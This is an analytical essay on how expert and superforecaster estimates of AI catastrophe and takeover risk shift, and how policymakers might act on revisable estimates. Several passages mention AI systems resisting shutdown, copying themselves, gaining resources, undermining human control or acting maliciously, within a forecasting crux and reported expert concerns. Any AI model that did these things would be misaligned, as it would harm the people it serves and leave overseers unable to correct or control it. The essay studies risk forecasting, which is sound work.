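| The writer with eleven reasons | 2025: 3.38% | 2026: 17.42% | Roughly the same event, but a new method |
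| Paul Christiano | 2023: 22% for an AI takeover, no date | September 2026: 15% for irreversible loss of control within three years | No, the periods differ |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026: 4% within a year | November 2026: nearer 10% than 1% within a year | Nearly |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Undated remark: 10% for AI wiping out humanity within 20 years | April 2024: over 50% for "the existential threat" | No, the second has no date or definition |

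In 2023, Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, estimated a 22% chance of AI takeover, made up of 15% from systems built by humans and 7% from successors built by those systems. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) gave a 4% chance of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control within one year and 15% within three years. Either his overall estimate has risen or he thinks most of the risk falls within those three years, since 15% is about two-thirds of 22%.

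Timing seems to be a large part of the change. In September, Paul Christiano wrote that AI might fully automate AI research within several months to several years, which could lead to superintelligence. He also cited recent incidents as evidence that AI agents trained to maximise reward might try to undermine human control. In November, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year unless developers slowed down (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026).

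Christiano's view of the danger once such systems exist may have changed less. In 2023 he gave a 50% chance of takeover if nobody tried to prevent it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, sums up his recent message as a 50% chance of disaster if developers proceed as fast as they can. The conditions differ and the second figure is a paraphrase, so the comparison only weakly suggests that his expected timing changed more than his view of the danger.

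The September and November estimates are much closer in meaning. Both cover about a year and allow for efforts to prevent the danger, and a takeover is much the same as irreversible loss of control. The November estimate's period starts 68 days later, so it includes slightly more of 2027, when Christiano expected the danger to be greater. If his views had not changed, this shift would have raised his estimate from 4% to about 4.4%.

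His exact words in November were that the risk was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". On a ratio scale, the midpoint between 1% and 10% is 3.2%, so that description would fit even an estimate of 4%. He may still have meant roughly 10%. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he pointed to new reasons to worry, including hundreds of mathematical results from AI systems in about a month and a finding by METR, a group that measures AI capabilities. His concern probably did increase, but it is hard to say by how much. In 2023 he warned that his numbers varied from day to day and asked readers to treat them as having half a significant figure, so a change from 4% to 10% is hard to distinguish from noise.

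Hinton's numbers are even harder to interpret. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025) quotes both of his remarks in the table, 10% and then over 50% in 2024, and he has more recently given 10–20%. These changes may not mean that he became more worried and then less worried, because "the existential threat" could include more than extinction and has no time limit. He might also have given his own impression on one occasion and allowed for other people's opinions on another, as the writer with eleven reasons did in going from 42% to 17%.

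### Reacting to weak and strong evidence

People tend to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, which can also distort estimates of AI risk. To measure this tendency, Augenblick and colleagues showed 500 people signals of 16 strengths about which of two equally likely possibilities was true. The subjects overreacted to signals that were right less than about 64% of the time and underreacted to more reliable ones. They treated the weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were.

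To describe the pattern, the researchers used the formula

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76,

where strength is the logarithm of how many times likelier the signal is if one possibility is true than if the other is. The table applies the formula to a forecaster who puts AI risk at 10%.

| Evidence for catastrophe | Correct new estimate | Estimate using perceived strength |
|---|---|---|
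| 1.1 times likelier if catastrophe is coming | 10.9% | 11.4% |
| 20 times likelier if catastrophe is coming | 69% | 46% |

A worrying but weak news story therefore raises her estimate by 1.4 points instead of 0.9. If ten such stories arrive separately, all worrying, her estimate rises to 33% when it should rise to 22%. When the subjects could buy information, they also bought too many weak signals and too few strong ones. Someone who reads AI news every day but never studies a long technical report may be making the same mistake.

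The formula comes from an abstract task in which the two possibilities started out equally likely, so the exact figures may not hold for AI risk. But Augenblick and colleagues also found that prices in betting and financial markets moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little when it was near, and most forecasts of AI catastrophe are about events years away. However, subjects who saw several signals at once gave too little weight to their number, so ten alarming stories in a single article might move a reader less than the formula suggests. Practice reduced both errors in the experiment, although the tasks had known correct answers.

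### Colleagues and headlines

Experts also learn from one another. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) wrote that recent events had already led him to expect transformative AI sooner, and that Christiano's interview pushed him further in that direction. He gave Christiano's opinion considerable weight because of Christiano's expertise, which is reasonable, since an expert may notice things that others miss.

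Forecasters can overreact by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a forecaster who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% sees a result that is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't, so she correctly raises her estimate to 25%. She then hears that a respected colleague has become more worried. If he is reacting to the same result and she treats his opinion as new evidence of equal strength, she will go to 50%. Some further rise may be justified if he interpreted the result better than she did, but she needs to know his reasons to tell how much. Similarly, public warnings from experts who read the same news and one another's posts are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent warnings.

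News coverage can make it hard to tell whether opinions are independent. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) presented Christiano as backing the researcher. Christiano's statement never mentions the researcher and gives its own reasons, but a reader of the headline could easily assume that the researcher had influenced Christiano.

Headlines also remove conditions and hedges. Constantin's headline gives Christiano's estimate of the risk as "about 10%", without the comparison to 1%. Mowshowitz opens with the 50% that would apply if developers pressed ahead at full speed, and Patel's introduction gives the one in three chance of superintelligence within a year. All three describe the same interview, but someone collecting numbers from the coverage could mistake them for a large disagreement or a rapid change of mind.

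Experts whose estimates have changed a lot also get more publicity. Suppose 100 experts all put the risk at 10%, and a year later their estimates have shifted by random amounts with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of three percentage points. The average estimate will be about the same, but the largest increase will typically be about 7.5 points, so a journalist looking for an expert whose estimate has nearly doubled will probably find one. Experts whose estimates stay the same have little reason to announce it, so published pairs of estimates probably exaggerate how much a typical expert's view changes.

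## How much further movement to expect

No group of experts has answered the same question about catastrophic AI risk for long enough to show how much their estimates change over five years. Anyone who wants to know how far a 10% estimate might move has to rely on indirect evidence, such as how estimates of other hazards have changed and what forecasters say would change their minds.

### Which hazard AI risk resembles

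Within about two months of discovering asteroid 2024 YR4, astronomers removed nearly all the uncertainty about whether it would hit Earth in 2032, because more measurements were bound to settle the matter. Measurements can't move a 10% estimate of AI risk close to zero or 100% in the same way, because nobody can measure what AI systems will do before they are built. Earthquake estimates are a closer match, since they change most when seismologists change the model. But seismologists choose from a short list of models, while *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds no stable scientific consensus for the most advanced AI systems, which it attributes to the speed of technical change.

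Natural hazards are still a useful guide, because they show how much competent specialists' estimates of rare events can change when the records are short. When the model changed, most published figures changed by less than a factor of two, but the Nankai earthquake estimate changed by a factor of up to four and the estimated frequency of super-eruptions by a factor of up to 42. AI specialists have less evidence than seismologists, so anyone who expects AI risk estimates to be steadier than earthquake estimates needs a reason.

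The comparison is weaker in other ways. Seismologists can check their models against thousands of small earthquakes, but nobody knows whether minor AI incidents are related to catastrophes the way small earthquakes are related to large ones. A fault also stays much the same while seismologists study it, whereas developers replace their AI systems every few months. The hazard record is therefore better evidence that a new model could cause a large revision than of how often to expect such revisions.

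### Warnings that change the danger

Forecasting an AI catastrophe might change its probability, unlike forecasting an earthquake. Governments or developers might respond to the forecast by taking precautions, which would lower the risk and make the forecast too high.

Suppose the risk is 20% if nobody worries, and each percentage point in the published estimate prompts enough precaution to lower the risk by half a point. If experts publish 20%, the risk falls to 10%. If they then publish 10%, people relax and the risk rises to 15%. Further updates give 12.5% and 13.75%, and the series settles at about 13.3%, the only estimate that stays correct after people react to it. The experts have revised their number repeatedly without learning anything new about AI. If they had understood the reaction from the start, they would have published 13.3% first.

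This also makes a decade without a catastrophe hard to interpret. Either the warnings were exaggerated or people heeded them, and the estimates alone can't show which.

### A range for the next five years

A coherent forecaster's expected movement equals the uncertainty she expects to lose, so an assumption about how much she will learn implies a typical size of revision. The table gives this size, as a root-mean-square change, for four starting estimates, assuming that 5%, 10% or 30% of the uncertainty is resolved within five years. Nobody has measured the actual share.

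| Estimate now | 5% of uncertainty resolved | 10% resolved | 30% resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.2 points | 3.1 points | 5.4 points |
| 5% | 4.9 points | 6.9 points | 11.9 points |
| 10% | 6.7 points | 9.5 points | 16.4 points |
| 25% | 9.7 points | 13.7 points | 23.7 points |

In the first row, the typical change is larger than the estimate itself, so it must come mostly from a small chance of a large rise. For example, a forecaster at 1% who expects her uncertainty to shrink by a tenth might have a 19 in 20 chance of falling to 0.3% and a 1 in 20 chance of rising to about 15%. After five years, most people in her position would say their estimate had hardly moved.

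These figures also include the possibility that the catastrophe happens. Suppose a forecaster at 10% puts two of those ten points in the next five years. She expects to lose 18% of her uncertainty just by finding out whether the catastrophe happens by then, but if it doesn't, her estimate drops only to 8.2%. Even the last column may be too low for people who expect the danger soon. A forecaster at 25% who puts 15 of those points in the next five years expects to lose 53% of her uncertainty this way. If the five years pass safely and she learns nothing else, her estimate will fall to about 12%.

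Observed changes can be put on the same scale by dividing the squared change by the starting uncertainty.

| Whose estimate | Change | Period | Squared change ÷ starting uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 5% to over 10% | 11 months | At least 5% |
| The writer with eleven reasons | 3.38% to 17.42% | About a year | 60% |
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts (mean for an extremely bad outcome) | 14% to 9% | 14 months | 2% |
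| Harvard audience (mean) | 50.5% to 56.9% | About an hour | 1.6% |

Both individuals moved at least as much in about a year as the 5% column gives for five years, the second mainly by changing method. They are not typical, since people rarely publish an unchanged estimate. The group averages moved less.

### What forecasters said would change their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to measure expected movement directly in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were concerned about AI, and the project's funder or people in the effective altruism movement had recommended most of them. Over eight weeks, the participants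 read, argued online and talked in pairs on video calls.

The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, which are questions whose answers might change someone's estimate. They made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent longer on four. For each crux, participants gave the probability that the event in question would happen, nearly always by 2030, and the probability of catastrophe if it did. The researchers then calculated the probability of catastrophe if the event did not happen. The table shows the group medians for five cruxes.

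| Crux, by 2030 | Concerned: if yes | Concerned: if no | Sceptics: if yes | Sceptics: if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 6% | 32% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 28% | 17% | 1.0% | 0.02% |
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 23% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
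| Major powers at war for at least a year | 40% | 19% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 20% | 24% | 0.12% | 0.10% |

For each group, the most informative crux was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Participants may have assumed that anything that persuaded people they trust would persuade them too. They probably didn't mean that they would simply copy their peers.

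Rosenberg and colleagues scored each crux by how much knowing its answer would improve a forecast, as a percentage of the improvement from knowing whether the catastrophe happens. The median participant's best crux scored about 5% in the concerned group and 10% among the sceptics. In the paper's illustration of these scores, a concerned forecaster who puts the risk at 25% sees a 20% chance of an event that would lower her estimate to about 6%. If it doesn't happen, her estimate rises to about 30%. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1% sees a 20% chance of an event that would raise her estimate to 3.4%. If it doesn't happen, her estimate falls to 0.4%.

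Their score is logarithmic, which gives extra weight to changes among very small probabilities. Measured by squared changes instead, learning the answer to the concerned forecaster's crux removes 4.7% of her uncertainty, which corresponds to a typical change of 9.4 points. The answer to the sceptic's crux removes only 1.4% of hers, a typical change of 1.2 points. Learning the answers to several cruxes would remove more, but the institute did not ask participants how they would react to combinations of answers. For someone at 25%, losing 5–10% of her uncertainty in five years therefore seems a reasonable guess, which implies a typical change of 10 to 14 points. A committed sceptic should expect less movement than the table's first column shows.

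The crux about AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown would narrow the disagreement most, but only slightly. In the median pair, the concerned participant put the risk at 22.9% and the sceptic at 0.2%. If testers found that AI could do these things, the estimates would move to 30.5% and 0.22%. If they didn't, the estimates would fall to 19.4% and just under 0.2%. The researchers calculated that the expected gap would shrink by about 5%, mainly because the concerned participant would lower their estimate if testers found nothing.

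Individuals also disagreed about whether a positive finding on this crux should raise or lower their estimates. Five concerned participants said it would raise theirs by 5 to 20 points, but one would drop from 60% to 3%. That participant thought testers would run such an experiment openly only with a system that was already safe.

Most of the cruxes will not be settled until 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. Early signs are mixed. Scribner reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control, but also reports that AI agents have recently acted maliciously on their own. Superforecasters probably still put the risk of extinction well below 5%, since those on the institute's panel recently gave only a 2.4% chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity,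 which is a much broader event.

During the project, the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said this was because governments and the public were taking the danger more seriously after the release of GPT-4, although concerned participants had often said that particular policies would not change their estimates much. One of the three went from 60% to 30% in eight weeks. That change was 38% of the total movement a coherent forecaster at 60% should expect before learning the answer.

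In *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), the institute also tested a way of finding better cruxes. It used interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters to write 75 questions about events that might signal danger. Eight superforecasters then said how the answers to some of them would change their estimates of human extinction from AI by 2100. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. But the best of these, about AI systems cutting large numbers of people off from their money, votes or freedom of movement, was only 3.6% as informative as knowing whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Metaculus has since opened some of the questions to public forecasts (Metaculus, *Conditional Trees*, 2024).

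A later pilot by METR and the institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely it was that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. If AI were to outperform human researchers on month-long projects, those medians would rise to 20.5% and 18%. However, the two groups also disagreed about whether extreme effects on society, such as a disaster on the scale of Covid, would follow, and they still disagreed when they assumed faster progress.

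### Why some estimates have barely moved

In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. In 2026, the institute's panel gave 2.4% for nearly the same event. The two groups were not identical, but four years of rapid progress seem to have hardly changed superforecasters' views. Either little of the news in that time was relevant to catastrophe, or they under-reacted to it.

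There was plenty of news about what AI can do, and much of it surprised them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. Experts did better but were also too slow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives an example from a test of very hard programming problems. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed. (One reader pointed out that this was five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had already solved three between them.)

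People who are surprised by AI's abilities need not raise their risk estimates. The median sceptic in the adversarial collaboration said in advance that AI solving novel mathematical problems would make almost no difference to her estimate. AI systems have since produced hundreds of new mathematical results, so a sceptic whose estimate is still about 0.1% may be responding as she said she would.

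Other answers from the same sceptics make it more plausible that they have under-reacted. Their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, against 2045 for the concerned group. They put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including outcomes short of extinction, at 30%, not far below the concerned group's 40%. If recent progress has made an early date much more likely, they should have moved some of that 30% into this century.

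Experts' views can also change even when their estimate for a fixed date barely does, because the date is getting closer. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a 0.35% chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) puts experts' current estimate at 0.3%. But the first estimate covered about eight and a half years and the second covers less than five, so the implied yearly risk has risen by more than half. Over the same four years, the experts' estimate for 2050 fell from 5% to 2%, though most of the experts were different.

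Better data could distinguish irrelevant news from under-reaction to relevant news. The most direct method is to ask people how an event would change their estimates, wait until it happens, and ask them again. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 10% and says that an event would raise her estimate to 20%. If it happens and she reports 12%, she has either under-reacted or seen something reassuring in the meantime. If most of a large panel also move less than they predicted and can't point to reassuring news, under-reaction becomes the more likely explanation. McCaslin and colleagues propose running a check of this kind as their questions begin to resolve in 2030.

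Repeated surveys of the same people would be another way to test whether they under-react to new evidence. If they do, those who raise their estimates one year will tend to raise them again the next, as they absorb the rest of the evidence. For coherent forecasters, one year's revision does not predict the average size or direction of the next. The test needs at least three rounds, and a large panel so that a few big revisions don't dominate the average.

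The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on 38 questions settled by mid-2025. Short-term accuracy therefore gives little reason to prefer either group's view of the long-term risk. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the tournament's 2030 questions will show whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead have different views about extinction.

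AI forecasters could provide a long series sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a dashboard for which several AI models estimate catastrophic risks every week, and how those risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower. Random errors of half a percentage point in each weekly figure would add 0.013 to the movement over five years, which is two-thirds of the total movement a coherent forecaster at 2% should ever expect. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that AI now matches or beats the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges.

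### If the numbers are only guesses

All of this assumes that the estimates are meaningful probabilities. If they aren't, their stability means very little. Hinton calls such figures gut feelings, and Shendruk argues that averaging them turns many baseless numbers into one. She quotes the academics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who say that forecasters have no special knowledge, evidence or models that make their hunches about extinction more credible than anyone else's.

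But one person's guesses can still contradict each other. Someone who gives a 1% chance of AI catastrophe, a 10% chance of a dangerous breakthrough and a 50% chance of catastrophe after such a breakthrough is being inconsistent, because the last two figures imply a risk of at least 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues checked 647 sets of three such numbers. They discarded six that were still contradictory after participants had a chance to correct them, and seven more that implied certainty and were probably mistakes. Numbers picked at random would contradict each other about half the time. The test is easy to pass, though, because anyone who says an event would make no difference passes automatically, and the sceptics often said so.

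The estimates are also too persistent to be random. The sceptics had all given less than 1% for extinction in 2022, and at the end of the 2023 project none gave more than 2% for existential catastrophe, a slightly broader event. The concerned group's estimates ranged from 2.4% to 55%. Participants evidently had settled attitudes, though these could reflect temperament as much as evidence.

Conditional estimates look less stable. Concerned participants twice estimated the probability of existential catastrophe if AI caused two separate mass-death events by 2030. Their median was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour. Given a difference that large, a later revision of ten points would mean little unless the forecaster could explain it.

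When forecasters give reasons for their estimates, other people can check those reasons without trusting the percentages. For example, three participants lowered their estimates in 2023 because of how governments and the public responded to GPT-4. If that response later faded, their estimates should have gone back up.

A single percentage also doesn't show how much of the uncertainty comes from ignorance. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a six-sided die. One side is known to have a star, and three others might. The chance of rolling a star is therefore between 1/6 and 4/6, and examining the other sides would give the exact figure. An expert could likewise put the risk of AI catastrophe between 1% and 40% to show how far she thinks her estimate could move as she learns more.

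## How to decide on an estimate that may be revised

Someone who must make a final choice today should act on her present probability, however likely it is to change. Suppose a government faces a 10% risk of losing 1,000 units of value and can remove the risk by spending 60. Its expected loss without the precaution is 100, so it should spend the 60. The expected loss is the same whether the 10% is firm or next year's evidence is sure to change it to 1% or 19% with equal probability, because the expected losses in those two cases, 10 and 190, average 100.

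An unstable estimate doesn't justify treating the risk as zero until experts settle on a number. Expected revisions matter only if the government can still change course after learning more.

### Acting now or waiting to learn

Now suppose the government can wait a year, find out whether the risk is 1% or 19%, and then decide. The table shows the government's expected cost, including spending and losses.

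| Choice | If the risk is 1% | If the risk is 19% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 10 | 190 | 100 |
| Act now | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wait a year, with no danger in the meantime | 10 | 60 | 35 |
| Wait a year in which 40% of the danger falls | 10 | 131 | 71 |

If the year of waiting is safe, waiting saves 25 units on average, because half the time the government discovers that it doesn't need the precaution. Those 25 units are the value of information, the most the government should pay for research that would give the answer. The information is valuable only because it could change the decision. The precaution is worth buying whenever the risk is above 6%, so if research could only move the estimate to 8% or 12%, the government would buy the precaution either way and the research would be worth nothing.

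The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a related argument about conservation in 1974. A developer who builds on a wild valley can't restore it if people later value it more than they expected, whereas a valley left alone can still be developed. Arrow and Fisher showed that a decision-maker who expects to learn more should count the loss of that choice against building, even if she is indifferent to risk. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open "option value".

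With AI, option value favours waiting because money spent on a precaution can't be recovered if the danger turns out to be small, but it also favours acting before the evidence is complete because a catastrophe is irreversible. Acting at once becomes cheaper than waiting a year when about 28% of the danger falls within that year. In the table's last row the share is 40%, so acting at once is cheaper. The decision therefore depends on when the danger is due as well as on its size, and those who expect advanced AI soonest have the least to gain from waiting.

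A temporary measure may be better than either choice. If the government could hold off all the danger for a year at a cost of 10 units, then decide, its average cost would be 45. In July 2026, over a thousand employees of AI companies asked for something like this in a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that society "may need the option to buy time" and lacks the tools to do so. Such tools would be useful even to people who hope never to need them, and the statement asks the American government to support an international effort to develop them.

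Delay is worthwhile only if people use the time to learn something or prepare. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) uses this argument to explain why he rejected a slowdown in 2023 and supports one now. He writes that the models of 2023 could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangers of later models. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he thinks an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

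A pause is also much less appealing if nobody can end it. In the example, suppose the loss from a pause that gets stuck equals the loss from the permanent precaution. Pausing is then better than taking the permanent precaution immediately only if the chance of getting stuck is below 60%. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks that chance is low, because people are unlikely to forget about a technology with such large benefits. A pseudonymous writer, wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that a pause would scare off investors and that the momentum behind AI would be hard to rebuild. Computing would still get cheaper, though, so lost investment alone seems more likely to cause a long delay than a permanent one. The same writer considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate existential risk, and would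 therefore put the loss from a stuck pause far above 60. Two people who agree on a 10% estimate, and on how much it might move, could still disagree about pausing because they differ on how likely a pause is to get stuck or how bad that would be.

### Reporting how far the number could move

The choice between acting and waiting depends on how much the estimate might change. A 10% estimate might become 1% or 19%, or only 8% or 12%, and the figure alone doesn't show which. Philosophers call an estimate resilient if likely new evidence would barely change it. Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, advises forecasters to give their exact best guess and say how far they expect it to move.

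Lewis uses the example of a forecaster who puts the chance of a declared famine in South Sudan at 12%. She might say "about 10%" or "fairly unlikely" to avoid seeming overconfident, but rounding to 10% lowers the result of every later calculation by a sixth and doesn't show how unsure she is. She could instead say 12% and add that she would expect to move by six points if she spent another five hours on the question. Or she could give a range that she is 95% sure contains the median answer superforecasters would give. The range suits AI catastrophe better because she can compare her estimate with that of a better judge without waiting for the outcome.

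When describing how resilient an estimate is, a forecaster has to specify the evidence that might change it. An estimate may change little after another hour's thought but a lot after a year of news, or the reverse. In the adversarial collaboration, an hour's thought more than halved the concerned group's median for one conditional risk. A government adviser might report "10%, and I expect it to change by about seven points over the next five years, mostly through a small chance of a large rise".

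Experts may not lose credibility by admitting this much uncertainty. According to AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* of research on public trust, people who see a number with its uncertainty stated numerically trust the number less but trust its source no less. That research covered facts and statistics, so readers may react differently to a judgement about extinction.

### Deciding in advance what will follow

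Organisations that deal with natural hazards often agree beforehand which changes in an estimate will lead to action, and they rarely make a new decision every time the estimate changes.

The International Asteroid Warning Network issues a notification when an object more than about 10 metres across has over a 1% chance of hitting Earth. Further steps have their own thresholds.

| Step | Chance of impact | Size | Time until impact |
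|---|---|---|---|
| Notify governments | Over 1% | Over 10 m | Any |
| Start planning possible space missions | Over 1% | Over 50 m | Within 50 years |
| Start preparing on the ground | Over 10% | Over 20 m | Within 20 years |

Asteroid 2024 YR4 met the conditions for the first two steps, and the network issued its notification on 29 January 2025. The odds of impact never came near the 10% needed for the third step. A coherent estimate of 1% has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching 10%, so at most ten in a hundred such alerts should lead to preparations on the ground. The one asteroid in a hundred that will hit will be among those ten, provided that astronomers track it long enough. Expensive preparations can therefore wait for better evidence without delaying the earlier steps.

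Building codes respond to revised earthquake maps more slowly. A new edition of the main American standard for structural loads comes out about every six years, so engineers don't redesign buildings whenever seismologists publish a new result. Near well-known active faults, the standard caps the shaking that designers must allow for, based on the shaking expected from a large earthquake on that fault. Once the cap applies, a higher earthquake probability doesn't change the design requirement. The standard also sorts buildings into lettered categories with different construction rules. Most small revisions leave a building's category unchanged, but one near a boundary can move the building into a stricter category and raise its cost considerably.

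New Zealand went further for existing buildings by tying the test to a fixed date. Under rules that took effect in 2017, engineers judged whether a building was earthquake-prone by the shaking that a new building would have had to withstand on 1 July of that year. When the 2022 hazard model raised the estimated shaking by about half on average, buildings that owners had just strengthened did not fail the test. But if the new model is right, some buildings that pass are more dangerous than the test implies. Keeping a rule fixed protects people from noise in the estimates but also delays their response to real discoveries.

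The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which England's Environment Agency published in 2012, deals with uncertainty about how fast the sea will rise. The agency set out several possible sequences of flood defences instead of building at once for the worst case. It monitors ten indicators, including sea level and the condition of the existing walls, to decide when to take the next step. In its 2023 update, it brought forward the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier by 15 years, to 2050.

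Plans like this have to allow for construction time. Suppose a new barrier takes 30 years to plan and build, and the sea is rising by 8 millimetres a year. The sea will rise another 24 centimetres during the work, so planners must start when it is 24 centimetres below the level the old barrier can handle. If the rise speeds up to 16 millimetres a year, they need a margin of 48 centimetres. A trigger based on the slower rate would come 15 years too late.

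### How people read a revision

When an estimate changes, people tend to expect it to keep changing in the same direction. In one experiment, 62 students in Oslo read about a climate scientist who put the chance of a certain amount of warming at 70%. On average, students who read that her earlier estimate was 60% expected her next one to be 75%, while those who read that it was 80% expected 62%. Only about one in six predictions in the experiment repeated the latest estimate.

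Researchers repeated the experiment with 243 Americans and told half of them that a computer had made the forecasts. Most of that half also expected the trend to continue, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on a belief that scientists are slow to change their minds. The students may have held that belief, which would have made it sensible to expect a further rise. Hohle and Teigen (2019), in *When probabilities change*, found that the trend effect persisted when people thought about the forecast more deliberately.

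A coherent forecaster's latest estimate already includes the evidence that moved it. A minister who sees an AI risk estimate rise from 5% to 10% and prepares for 15% is counting that evidence twice. A fall from 10% to 5% could likewise mislead him into expecting the risk to keep falling toward zero. He would have reason to expect more movement in the same direction only if he had grounds to think the forecaster under-reacts to evidence, as some AI forecasters may.

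Officials also worry that people will ignore future warnings if earlier ones were false alarms. The evidence for this effect is mixed. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter reported in 2009 that American tornadoes killed more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12–29% more deaths. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed residents of the Carolina coast after two hurricanes in 1996 and found little sign that an unnecessary evacuation for the first had made people less willing to leave for the second.

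The tornado study measured deaths, which matter most, but it compared places that may differ in other ways. The hurricane survey asked people about their own decisions, but covered only a few weeks and one recent false alarm. An experiment that Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn published in 2015 avoids some of these problems. Their subjects decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes wrong. Very high rates of false alarms led to worse decisions, but lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast made people more likely to follow the advice and improved their decisions.

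There is a case for publishing the probability along with the warning. If astronomers announce a 1% chance of impact and explain that 99 in 100 such alerts will end harmlessly, they have already told the public that they will probably withdraw the alert. Experts who warn of an AI catastrophe have a harder task, because a few years without one won't show whether their warning was false.

### Risks that are far above the limit

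Revising an estimate changes a decision only if the estimate crosses the threshold at which the decision-maker would act differently. For some decisions about AI, current estimates are so far above that threshold that even large revisions would not change the decision.

Thompson, who co-authored the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, points out in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) that people would treat a 10% risk of catastrophe as intolerable in nuclear power or aviation. The experts in that study put 18 AI risks at that level or higher. The researchers caution against adding the 18 figures together because the categories overlap.

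*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) reports that American regulators require failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. This hourly limit is hard to compare with a probability for the whole world. A fleet that flies 50 million hours a year could meet it and still have a failure of a given kind about every 20 years, killing perhaps a few hundred people. The catastrophes in the Delphi study are far larger, so a society that applied aviation's standards consistently would presumably require them to be much less likely.

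Suppose a decision-maker would accept at most a one in 10,000 risk of an existential catastrophe from AI this century. An estimate of 10% is a thousand times that limit, and would still be about 30 times the limit if experts halved it every year for five years. Even the median estimate among the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, 0.12%, is 12 times the limit. People who disagree widely about the size of the risk could therefore agree that it is unacceptable.

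They would still disagree about how much to spend on reducing it. In the earlier example, removing a 10% risk is worth up to 100 units, while removing a 0.12% risk is worth only 1.2. The precaution that costs 60 is therefore worth buying for the first group but not for the second. Revising an estimate affects how much to spend much more than it affects whether to act at all.

### Triggers based on what models can do

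AI companies have mostly tied their safety rules to the abilities of their models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was built on if-then commitments, which required stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain level of ability, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

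Such triggers have several advantages over a rule like "pause if experts put the risk above 10%". Survey answers change with the wording of the question and the choice of respondents, whereas outsiders can repeat a test of a model. Forecasters have also predicted many test scores fairly well, so a company can estimate when it will need its safeguards. Two people who put the risk at 0.1% and 25% can still agree on what to do if a model can design a weapon, since they may disagree mainly about whether that will ever happen. If they agree on the threshold in advance, neither can move it later to suit the result.

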